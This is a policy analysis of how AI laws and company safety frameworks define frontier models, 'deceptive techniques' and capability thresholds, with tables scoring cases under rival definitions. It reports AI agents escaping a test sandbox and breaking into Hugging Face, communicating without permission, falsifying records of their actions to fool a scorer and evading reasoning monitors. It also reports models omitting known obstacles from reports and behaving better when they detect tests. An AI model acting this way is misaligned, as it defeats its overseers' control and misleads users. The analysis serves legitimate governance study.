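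Counting the operations also gets harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computing used for a failed training technique, or by a model that keeps learning after release. They also imagine a model above the threshold that discovers a more efficient design, which its developer uses to train a second model below the threshold. Someone has to decide whether the second model also counts as a frontier model. States with identical definitions might answer such questions differently, so a model could be a frontier model in Illinois but not in New York.

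If a law were triggered by a company's spending, the company's status would not change with each release, and companies already keep accounts of what they spend. The duties could extend to matters that aren't specific to one model, such as protecting secret algorithms or watching for employees who might sabotage safety systems. Such a law could also have required a release report for each of Anthropic's 2026 models that fell below SB 53's threshold.

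A spending test would exempt a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for models still have a role. For now, they see the frontier as the work of five to ten American firms that spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A spending test suits those conditions, but it would work poorly if efficient methods spread to companies with modest budgets.

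A spending threshold also becomes outdated as prices and budgets rise, and companies can move above and below it. The FRONTIER Act reduces the second problem by adding up three years of spending and revenue, so one low year would not usually drop a developer below the threshold. But it recalculates the total every month, so a company that cut its budget could still fall below the threshold partway through an audit.

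SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act all use financial tests to decide which developers have the heaviest duties, but only among companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan would remove the compute condition. A legislature that did so could later revise its technical definition of a frontier model without releasing any large developer from the duties it owed as a company.

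## Redefining deceptive behaviour

Some terms in AI laws have no numerical threshold for a regulator to adjust. California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain cases in which a model uses "deceptive techniques", but it does not define deception. A court could therefore change which incidents developers have to report by deciding whether deception requires an intent to mislead. Applying rival definitions to the same cases gives an idea of how many incidents that decision would affect.

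### Four legal tests

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury after a loss of control. The fourth requires no harm and, according to AGORA's copy of the statute, occurs when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) leaves out the two quoted conditions, so a developer that relied on its summary would report incidents that the statute does not cover.

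The words "to subvert" could describe the model's purpose or only the result of what it did. Purpose is the more natural reading, because people seldom use a technique to do something by accident. New York's RAISE Act contains a very similar category, as Mondaq explains, but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. The same uncertainty will exist in a second state from January 2027.

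Executive Order 14110 used deception to classify models rather than incidents. *Legal Considerations* quotes one of the order's examples of a dangerous ability, evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". A model could qualify on ability alone, whatever its intentions and even if it had never deceived anyone. "Obfuscation" also covers concealment that creates no false belief, such as writing code too tangled for any reviewer to follow.

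Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act protects people in general, not developers. It bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The technique must impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The wording combines intent and effect somewhat awkwardly. "Purposefully" may apply to both manipulative and deceptive techniques or only to manipulative ones, but the distortion can be accidental either way. According to recital 29, the provider need not have intended the harm.

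The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, set out the simplest legal test in its 1983 policy statement on deception. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances" about something material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices. Intent does not matter, so if a company advertises that its chatbot never stores conversations, and its founder mistakenly believes this, the claim is still deceptive.

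### What researchers count as deception

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, one false answer is not enough. There must be a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to mislead people and that results from training the system to achieve something else, such as winning a game. This avoids the question of whether AI systems literally have beliefs and goals.

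Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, do require intent, but they define it by what an agent would do in other circumstances. They model agents' decisions and the consequences as a causal game. One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that it does not itself believe. In simplified form, an agent that omits a fact intends the resulting false belief if:

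U(honest report, with the false belief guaranteed) ≥ U(omission)

U is the reward the agent expects. Suppose an agent earns 1 point only if the user believes a job is complete. Omitting a problem earns 1 and admitting it earns 0. If the user were certain to believe the job was complete anyway, admitting the problem would also earn 1, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the omission. It therefore omitted the problem to produce the false belief. Now suppose the reward doesn't depend on the user's belief, and a short report that omits the problem earns 1 point while a longer one that admits it earns 0.7. Even if the user were certain to believe the job was complete, the honest report would still earn only 0.7. In this case the agent omitted the problem to keep its report short, and the false belief was a side effect.

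An experimenter could approximate this test by telling the agent that the user has already accepted the work. If the agent then mentions problems it had left out, it probably left them out to win acceptance.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates lying from error. It counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false and intends the recipient to accept it as true. The researchers first ask a model neutral questions to establish what it consistently believes, then pressure it to say something else. If a model normally answers that a festival was a fraud but denies it when writing for the organisers' publicity team, it has lied. If it gives the same wrong answer in both situations, it is inaccurate but not dishonest. Larger models were more accurate on the benchmark but not more honest, and a test that only counted false statements would miss this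 difference.

A newer proposal replaces the yes-or-no question with a scale. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates incidents separately for overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended. Deceptiveness depends on the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to users or erasing records. Separate ratings suit investigators because an agent can break into a computer without hiding anything. However, a legislature that adopted the scale would have to choose a numerical cut-off and keep it up to date.

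In August 2026, OpenAI proposed a requirement that does not depend on deception, so nobody would need to establish what a model was trying to make anyone believe. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

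| Definition | Who is misled | Does intent count? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The model's developer | Probably |
| Executive Order 14110 | Whoever controls or oversees the model | No, only ability |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A person or group | Not for the distortion or the harm |
| Federal Trade Commission | A reasonable consumer | No |
| Park and colleagues | Anyone, as a regular pattern | No, but the pattern must serve another goal |
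| Ward and colleagues | Another agent | Yes |
| MASK | The recipient of a statement | Yes |
| METR's scale | Users or anyone who might detect the conduct | Largely, since the steps are meant to conceal |

### Ordinary cases

In November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Clubic's French news article *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex* reports that, in two of OpenAI's tests, they failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file they were supposed to edit, more often than earlier models did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reduced the problem. Thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the models, describes the obstacles as "known". That rules out a sincere error, but it does not establish that the models omitted them in order to mislead.

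The Federal Trade Commission's test would probably cover a commercial agent that did this, since a reasonable customer would take a report that mentions no problems to mean the file had been edited. MASK would not count it as a lie unless the agent also stated it had edited the file. Under the definition by Ward and colleagues, whether the omission is deceptive depends on why the agent left the obstacle out. SB 53 does not apply, because a missing file has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

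People already use different words for this kind of conduct. OpenAI shelved an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. The Wall Street Journal described the model's failures to disclose its actions accurately as deception, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, instead referred to how the model "communicates back to the user" about its work. An analyst who counted cases of deception by searching for that word would include the September model but might miss the November ones.

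The definitions differ more on sincere errors. Suppose an agent reports that a program passed all its checks because a faulty testing tool gave it the wrong result. Every definition that requires intent excludes this error, and so does Park and colleagues' definition if it happens only once. The Federal Trade Commission's test could cover it if the company sold the agent as a reliable checker and customers relied on its reports.

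Role play is the easiest case. If a user asks a chatbot to play a sea captain and it says it was born in 1790, the statement is false and the model has information that contradicts it, but no reasonable user would be misled. None of the eight definitions covers this reply. That could change with the audience, because the Federal Trade Commission judges a practice aimed at a particular group from that group's point of view. A companion app for young teenagers might mislead them by insisting that its character is a real person. MASK has a similar difficulty because some of its prompts give the model a job, and people may disagree about whether a model that speaks for a company is lying or playing a part.

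### Better behaviour during a test

The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had found such signs in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Recognising a test is not deception, but it is harder to classify a model that behaves better because it has recognised the test, which leads its developer to expect better conduct after release than it will get.

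This behaviour is deceptive under the definition in *AI Deception* if it happens regularly and serves a goal such as a high score. MASK does not cover it because the model makes no false statement. METR's scale probably covers it, because its examples of deceptive behaviour include "unwanted metagaming", meaning reasoning about the test instead of the task. Thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on some biology tests "whether or not that was a conscious choice", wording that amounts to an effect test.

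SB 53 might apply if the behaviour undermined safety checks and demonstrated enough risk. But it exempts from reporting conduct that an evaluation was designed to bring out, and such an evaluation is the best way to detect a model that behaves well only under observation. The exemption makes sense when a model only does what the test was built to provoke, but less sense when the result suggests that the model misled its developer in every earlier test.

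### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let outside investigators examine about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to get a passing score anyway.

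At least a fifth of the agents in the sample showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. At least 96 records contained false entries, although all those the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests. Whenever agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to trick the automated scorer, not people. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary of the report that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the most severe exceptions, an agent proposed a malicious change to some software under a misleading description.

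It is doubtful whether OpenAI had to report any of this to California. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the reporting duty covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, but there is a category for deception too. The article also says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That overstates the exception, which covers only evaluations designed to bring out deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI's measured hacking.

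The other conditions are harder to assess. OpenAI ran the scorer, so tricking it could count as deceiving OpenAI, but a scorer is not obviously part of the company's controls or monitoring. The agents defeated OpenAI's controls when they escaped, but mainly by exploiting software flaws, which is not necessarily deceptive. A large cyberattack without human supervision could well demonstrate increased catastrophic risk. The models would also have to meet the compute threshold for frontier models. LawAI concludes that the break-in may have met one or more of the conditions for deception, but that it is far less clear whether it met them all.

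Officials seem to agree that the law has limits here. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called its failure to cover the break-in a mistake. An earlier draft might have covered the break-in without any argument about deception. Late amendments added the requirement of death or bodily injury to the loss-of-control category, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

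The table gives a tentative score for each case under each definition. "Depends" means the answer depends on the model's reasons, which outsiders may not know.

| Definition | Missing file | Sincere error | Role play | Better conduct in tests | Break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | No | No | Possibly | Doubtful |
| Executive Order 14110 | No | No | No | Possibly | Probably |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Only if significant harm is likely | No | No | No | No |
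| Federal Trade Commission | Probably | Possibly | No | No | No |
| Park and colleagues | If regular | No | No | If regular | Mostly attempts |
| Ward and colleagues | Depends | No | No | Depends | Mostly attempts |
| MASK | No | No | No | No | In a few instances |
| METR's scale | Possibly | No | No | Probably | Yes |

The definitions fully agree only about role play. They disagree most about the break-in, partly because lying differs from deceiving. An agent can lie without being believed, but under Park's and Ward's definitions it deceives only if someone ends up with a false belief.

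### Replacing intent with effect

Suppose a state requires developers to report every "deceptive incident", whether or not it involves catastrophic risk. At first, an incident counts as deceptive if a model gives false information, or withholds information, *in order to* mislead a person or a monitoring system. The legislature later keeps the word "deceptive" but changes the test to whether the model's conduct was *likely* to mislead a reasonable recipient about something important.

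| Case | Intent test | Effect test | Result of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing file | Unproven | Met | Enters |
| Sincere error | Not met | Met if the error was important | Enters |
| Role play | Not met | Not met | None |
| Better conduct in tests | Unproven | Met | Enters |
| False records in the break-in | Met | Not met | Leaves |

An effect test adds three of the cases but loses the false records, so it is not simply broader, as most people would expect it to be. The records were unlikely to mislead anyone because they were obvious tests and OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to fool. The misleading description of the software change might still count under both the intent and effect tests. The legislature could bring the records back by covering attempts to mislead, but that would again require evidence of intent.

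A law's purpose should determine which test it uses. A customer who relies on a false report suffers the same loss whether or not the agent meant to mislead, so an effect test suits consumer protection. Intent matters more for keeping control of a model, because a model that deliberately conceals its actions may also try to get round the next safeguard, while one that has made a mistake normally will not. If California replaced intent with effect in SB 53 and dropped the condition about subverting controls, it would change the purpose of the category as well as the test.

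The difficulty of proving intent is a strong argument on the other side. The investigators of the break-in could judge the agents' motives only because they could read the agents' written reasoning. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra is better in some tests than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read such reasoning. If that trend continues, investigators could prove intent in fewer cases simply because they have less evidence.

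California's lawsuit over the break-in shows how a prosecutor can avoid the problem. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for creating a public nuisance and for unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint accuses the models of trying to "deceive monitors", according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), but it also calls the company's own safety promises deceptive. Under the state law on such practices, courts judge whether a practice is fraudulent by whether the public is likely to be deceived, so the state doesn't have to prove that anyone, human or machine, intended to deceive. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.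 No court has yet ruled on the claims.

### Why the counts stop being comparable

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish yearly reports with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first is due by 1 January 2027. If the meaning of deception changed between two reports, readers could mistake the effect of the new definition for a change in how models behave.

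A hypothetical regulator has 100 case files from 2027. Thirty meet both the intent test and the effect test, ten meet only the intent test, fifty meet only the effect test, and ten meet neither. The legislature switches from the intent test to the effect test at the end of that year.

| Year | Incidents under the intent test | Incidents under the effect test |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | **40** | 80 |
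| 2028 | 36 | **90** |

The figures in bold are the ones the regulator would publish if it applied only the test in force. They suggest that deceptive incidents rose by 125 per cent, from 40 to 90. The increase has two parts:

90 − 40 = (90 − 80) + (80 − 40) = 10 + 40

Of the 50 additional incidents, only ten reflect a change in what happened, and the other forty come from the new definition. Incidents rose by 12.5 per cent under the effect test and fell by 10 per cent under the intent test. Together, these figures suggest that models misled people more often but set out to do so less often.

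To produce this table, the regulator has to score the 2027 files under the new test and the 2028 files under the old one. After the FBI broadened its definition of rape in 2013, it likewise published figures under both definitions for several years so that readers could separate the effect of the new wording from a change in crime.

Re-scoring works only if the regulator has kept the right cases. If developers had to report only incidents that met the intent test, the regulator would have 40 files from 2027 instead of 100, and 30 of those would also meet the effect test. Incidents would appear to have tripled, from 30 to 90, because the 50 that met only the effect test were never reported. The regulator could reduce this problem by asking developers to keep records of near misses before it changes the definition, or by using both tests for a trial year.

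The files also need enough detail to be re-scored. California's reporting form must cover the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could complete it without saying who received the false information or what they did as a result, which a later official would need to know to apply an effect test. To apply an intent test, the official would need the model's written reasoning or the results of experiments on it. In practice, only the office itself could re-score the original reports, because the published reports combine the cases and SB 53 exempts the originals from the state's public records law.

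Some files will never contain enough evidence of intent. If this were true of 12 of the 60 files outside the 2027 intent count, that year's count should be reported as a range from 40 to 52. Two people could also score each file separately, without knowing which result would favour the new law. If they often disagreed, the regulator would learn that the wording was unclear before penalising anyone for misreading it.

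IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the office has full descriptions of these cases, officials could score them under several definitions before proposing a new one. But OpenAI selected the cases because it had lost control, so officials would learn little from them about omissions like the missing file. Officials should also use the new scores only for statistics. A developer that did not report a careless omission in 2027, when the law required intent, broke no rule, even if the revised count includes that omission.

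### Who could revise California's wording

The legislature should have included "critical safety incident" in the Department of Technology's annual review, because the meaning of "deceptive techniques" will probably need attention as models change. The statute doesn't forbid the department from commenting on the term, but it doesn't require it to do so.

The legislature can amend the definition at any time. A court could settle whether intent counts if the attorney general sued a developer for failing to report an incident, but it would have to interpret the words already in the statute. The Office of Emergency Services has no express power to define the term, but its reading will matter in practice because it decides how to review reports and what to ask for on its form.

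The office could achieve much the same result indirectly. It may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to SB 53's or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, and breaching that standard also violates California's law. If a federal agency adopted an effect test that also covered everything SB 53 covers, the office could designate it, and the new test would apply to every developer that opted in. The office would have to withdraw the designation if the agency later narrowed the test too far.

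New York may be able to act more directly, because the office that writes rules under the RAISE Act could probably explain what "deceptive techniques" means in the Act. Its interpretation would not bind California, but a developer that reports to both states would have little reason to keep two definitions and would probably use the broader one.

Until someone clarifies what counts as deceptive behaviour, developers will do much of the interpreting themselves. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe in its published framework how it identifies critical safety incidents. A developer could use that framework to commit to reporting any model conduct likely to mislead its staff, regardless of intent. It could instead adopt a much narrower test, but that would not protect it if a court later read the statute more broadly.

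## When companies reword their own safety commitments

Companies' safety promises also depend on defined terms, and the meaning of some of these terms changes even if nobody rewrites them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess risks throughout the life of their AI systems, and not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

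The commitments apply to "frontier" AI, which the definition quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The definition gives no date for the comparison, so "most advanced" could refer to the day a company signed, the day it releases a model, or the day someone asks whether the promise applies.

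Suppose a company that signed in May 2024 releases Model X in January 2026, when X is the best model in the world. In March a rival releases a better one, Model Y. The first company also sells Model Z, a cheap model from 2026 that only matches the best models of May 2024. In April the three readings give different answers:

| "Most advanced" as of | Model X | Model Z |
|---|---|---|
| The company's signature | Covered | Covered |
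| The model's release | Covered | Not covered |
| Today | Not covered | Not covered |

The first reading would soon cover very ordinary models. It would also give earlier and later signatories different duties under the same words. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the best models had improved by then. The third reading stops covering Model X after two months, while customers are still using it. The second best fits a promise about a system's whole life, but a company that preferred the third could defend it from the text.

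The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, specifies the comparison more precisely. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been "widely deployed for at least 12 months", on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. Model X would therefore remain a frontier model until March 2027, when Model Y will have been in wide use for a year. A stronger model that its developer never released would not change X's status.

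The Forum uses this definition for membership purposes, where it does little harm if an old model no longer qualifies. It would work less well in a safety promise. If the company had promised to retest "every frontier model" twice a year, it could stop testing Model X in March 2027 without changing the promise, even if thousands of businesses still relied on the model.

### Anthropic's safety levels

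Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It sorted models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 straight away and promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3".

In October 2024, Anthropic narrowed the meaning of "ASL" (AI Safety Level). The term had referred to both models and safeguards, and now it referred only to safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this let the company match safeguards to specific capabilities instead of broad categories of model. In March 2025, it also dropped its commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance, saying that capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

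Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of abandoning one of its earliest promises. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise also included "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was nearing the next level, and that these were still missing.

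Obsolete has the stronger argument on substance, though "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic's main web page did not mention that it had dropped the commitment, but the changelog attached to the policy did. Anthropic first redefined ASL, then in March withdrew the promise itself, which had been public for 18 months but had not yet come due.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before the same release. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to stop. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way round the model's restrictions) than through theft by an employee. That argument is reasonable for weapons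 misuse, but Anthropic made the change eight days before the standard first applied to a released model. Whatever the reason, the change reduced what the standard covered, and a standard is easier to meet when it leaves out the attackers with the most access.

### What counts as doubling the pace of AI progress

The more consequential rewording concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a documented case that the company had identified and mitigated the risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

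Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The new version separated the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who favoured flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

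Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepted that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly but accused it of breaking promises people had relied on. Both points seem correct. A collective-action problem can justify a new policy, but the problem was just as foreseeable in 2023, when the company was receiving credit for the old one.

The rewritten policy has no threshold for entry-level research. It sets a much higher one, which Anthropic has since reworded twice.

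| Version | How Anthropic expressed the doubling |
|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Double the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities, not double researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Double both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate seen without it |

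Anthropic's own example helps show the difference. Suppose in a normal year developers use three times as much compute as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient, which makes a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years make an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9), so progress has doubled when a single year brings that much.

Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive, and algorithms improve ninefold in a year instead of threefold. If compute still grows only threefold, the year's scaleup is 27-fold. A reader who thought the February text referred to productivity would say AI had crossed the threshold. Under the April text it hasn't, because 27 is well short of 81.

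The July revision dealt with a different case, in which AI only prevents a slowdown. Without AI, progress would have slowed to threefold a year, perhaps because of a chip shortage, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, but the rate is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, since progress might continue at the same speed. It wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds its successors ever faster, and it conceded that this had been hard to turn into a workable test.

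On its website, Anthropic presented the April change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy's substance. It was franker in the changelog, which mentions "some substantive changes" that better reflected the company's intent. "Clarification" is a fair word for the April change, because the February text supported both readings. The July change altered the policy's coverage by settling a class of cases in the company's favour. Both changes kept the underlying concept of a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration. The February rewrite had replaced the underlying concept, because automating junior researchers and doubling the pace of the whole field are different events.

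These details matter because several commitments depend on the threshold. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it concludes that the model crosses the threshold. If a published risk report covers such a model and leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly. Anthropic has also committed to delay development, if necessary, when it has a highly capable model, is clearly ahead of its competitors, and lacks a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

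The July wording took effect one week before the assessment date of Anthropic's next risk report. The public version of that report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that figures in the private version of the risk report implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. On the scale of Anthropic's example, 1.97 is about a 76-fold scaleup in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. With a margin that small, the choice of baseline can determine whether a model counts as having crossed the threshold.

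On 9 November, in the safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole.

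The duty to obtain an outside review, however, depends on a report covering a *model* that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic has not named such a model. A strict reader could conclude that the company has met its most serious threshold without triggering the review attached to it. METR had already reviewed the August report's section on this subject, so this gap has had little practical effect so far.

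In August, before the announcement, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* called the new research threshold harder to parse but acceptable. thezvi was more worried about the May rewording of the threshold for novel biological weapons, which now tests only whether AI can substitute for scarce human experts. He also predicted that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. Anthropic's November determination is some evidence against that prediction, because the company could have kept waiting for better data.

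### OpenAI and persuasion

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. The framework rated models from low to critical in several categories of risk, including persuasion. A model was critical for persuasion if it could create content that would convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI committed to releasing only models rated medium or lower after safeguards, and to stop developing any model still rated critical.

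Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no persuasion category. It took effect in April 2025 and tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The company said the framework was for risks that met a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion did not meet it.

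Thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive". Thezvi agreed that society has to deal with much of the problem of persuasive AI, but argued that OpenAI still had to deal with its own part. A model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything seems very likely to threaten severe harm.

The two definitions of harm also undercut OpenAI's explanation. The 2023 definition covered risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. The 2025 definition refers to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the death or grave injury of thousands. The definition barely changed, so the change was mainly that OpenAI no longer thought persuasion belonged under it. The 2023 version would have required OpenAI to halt development of a model with critical powers of persuasion, but the 2025 version has no rule for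 such a model.

The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considered the revised framework's structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the framework did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, so it "isn't much of a commitment". This kind of vagueness can weaken a commitment as much as a narrower definition can.

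The remaining categories do have consequences. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might reach the critical threshold for cybersecurity. This evidence made work on monitoring and containing models during training more urgent. Similar evidence about persuasion would not have triggered anything under the same framework.

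### Google DeepMind and autonomy

Google DeepMind's framework relies on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards. The first version, from May 2024, included autonomy as a domain (AGORA archive entry, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*). A model reached the autonomy level if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented computers.

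By February 2025 the company had replaced that level with one for deceptive alignment, which appears in the summary in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. The new level covered models with enough awareness of their situation, and enough ability to get around basic oversight, that the company could not rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

The two levels describe different capabilities. A model that openly rented servers and copied itself would have reached the old level but perhaps not the new one. A model that could hide its intentions from reviewers but could not manage a cloud account would reach only the new level. Google DeepMind therefore replaced the old level, even though both address loss of control. It presented the new level as a response to AI systems that might deliberately undermine human control, which explains why it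 added deception but not why it removed self-copying. The change was less disruptive because the company had aimed to fully implement the first version only by early 2025.

The framework has changed twice more. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced "sharpened" definitions of its critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest measures. Sharpening a definition can shrink a commitment, because a capability that no longer counts as critical no longer triggers the measures reserved for that level. The company said, however, that it continues to apply safeguards before models reach those levels. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains and merged misalignment with AI research.

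*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, considers the latest version of the framework an improvement, especially for its tracked levels and stronger security standard. It criticises the thin governance section and the continued reliance on internal judgement. It also notes that this was the only version the company issued without a press release, so outsiders had to compare the documents to learn what had changed.

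### What the law now requires

SB 53 gives California's Attorney General authority over some of these documents. A large developer that materially modifies its required framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law also bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Illinois has the same 30-day rule (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), but large developers there won't need a framework until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

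The deadline lets a company act on a change to its framework before publishing or explaining it. Suppose a framework requires outside testing for any model that scores 80 or more on a biology test. On 1 March the developer raises the cut-off to 90. On 5 March it releases a model that scored 85, without outside testing. On 31 March it publishes the new text and explains that the old test had become too easy. It has met the deadline, and it will say that the release complied with the framework as amended. The Attorney General could reasonably reply that the published version still applied on 5 March, but the statute doesn't clearly settle the point. Anthropic's own rule for its scaling policy is stricter, since the company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

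SB 53 doesn't require anyone to approve a developer's justification for a material change, and it sets no standard for a good one. A developer could apparently justify a change by saying that its competitors do less. The developer makes the first judgement about whether a change is material, so a company that described a rewording as a clarification might publish no justification, and outsiders would have to notice the difference themselves.

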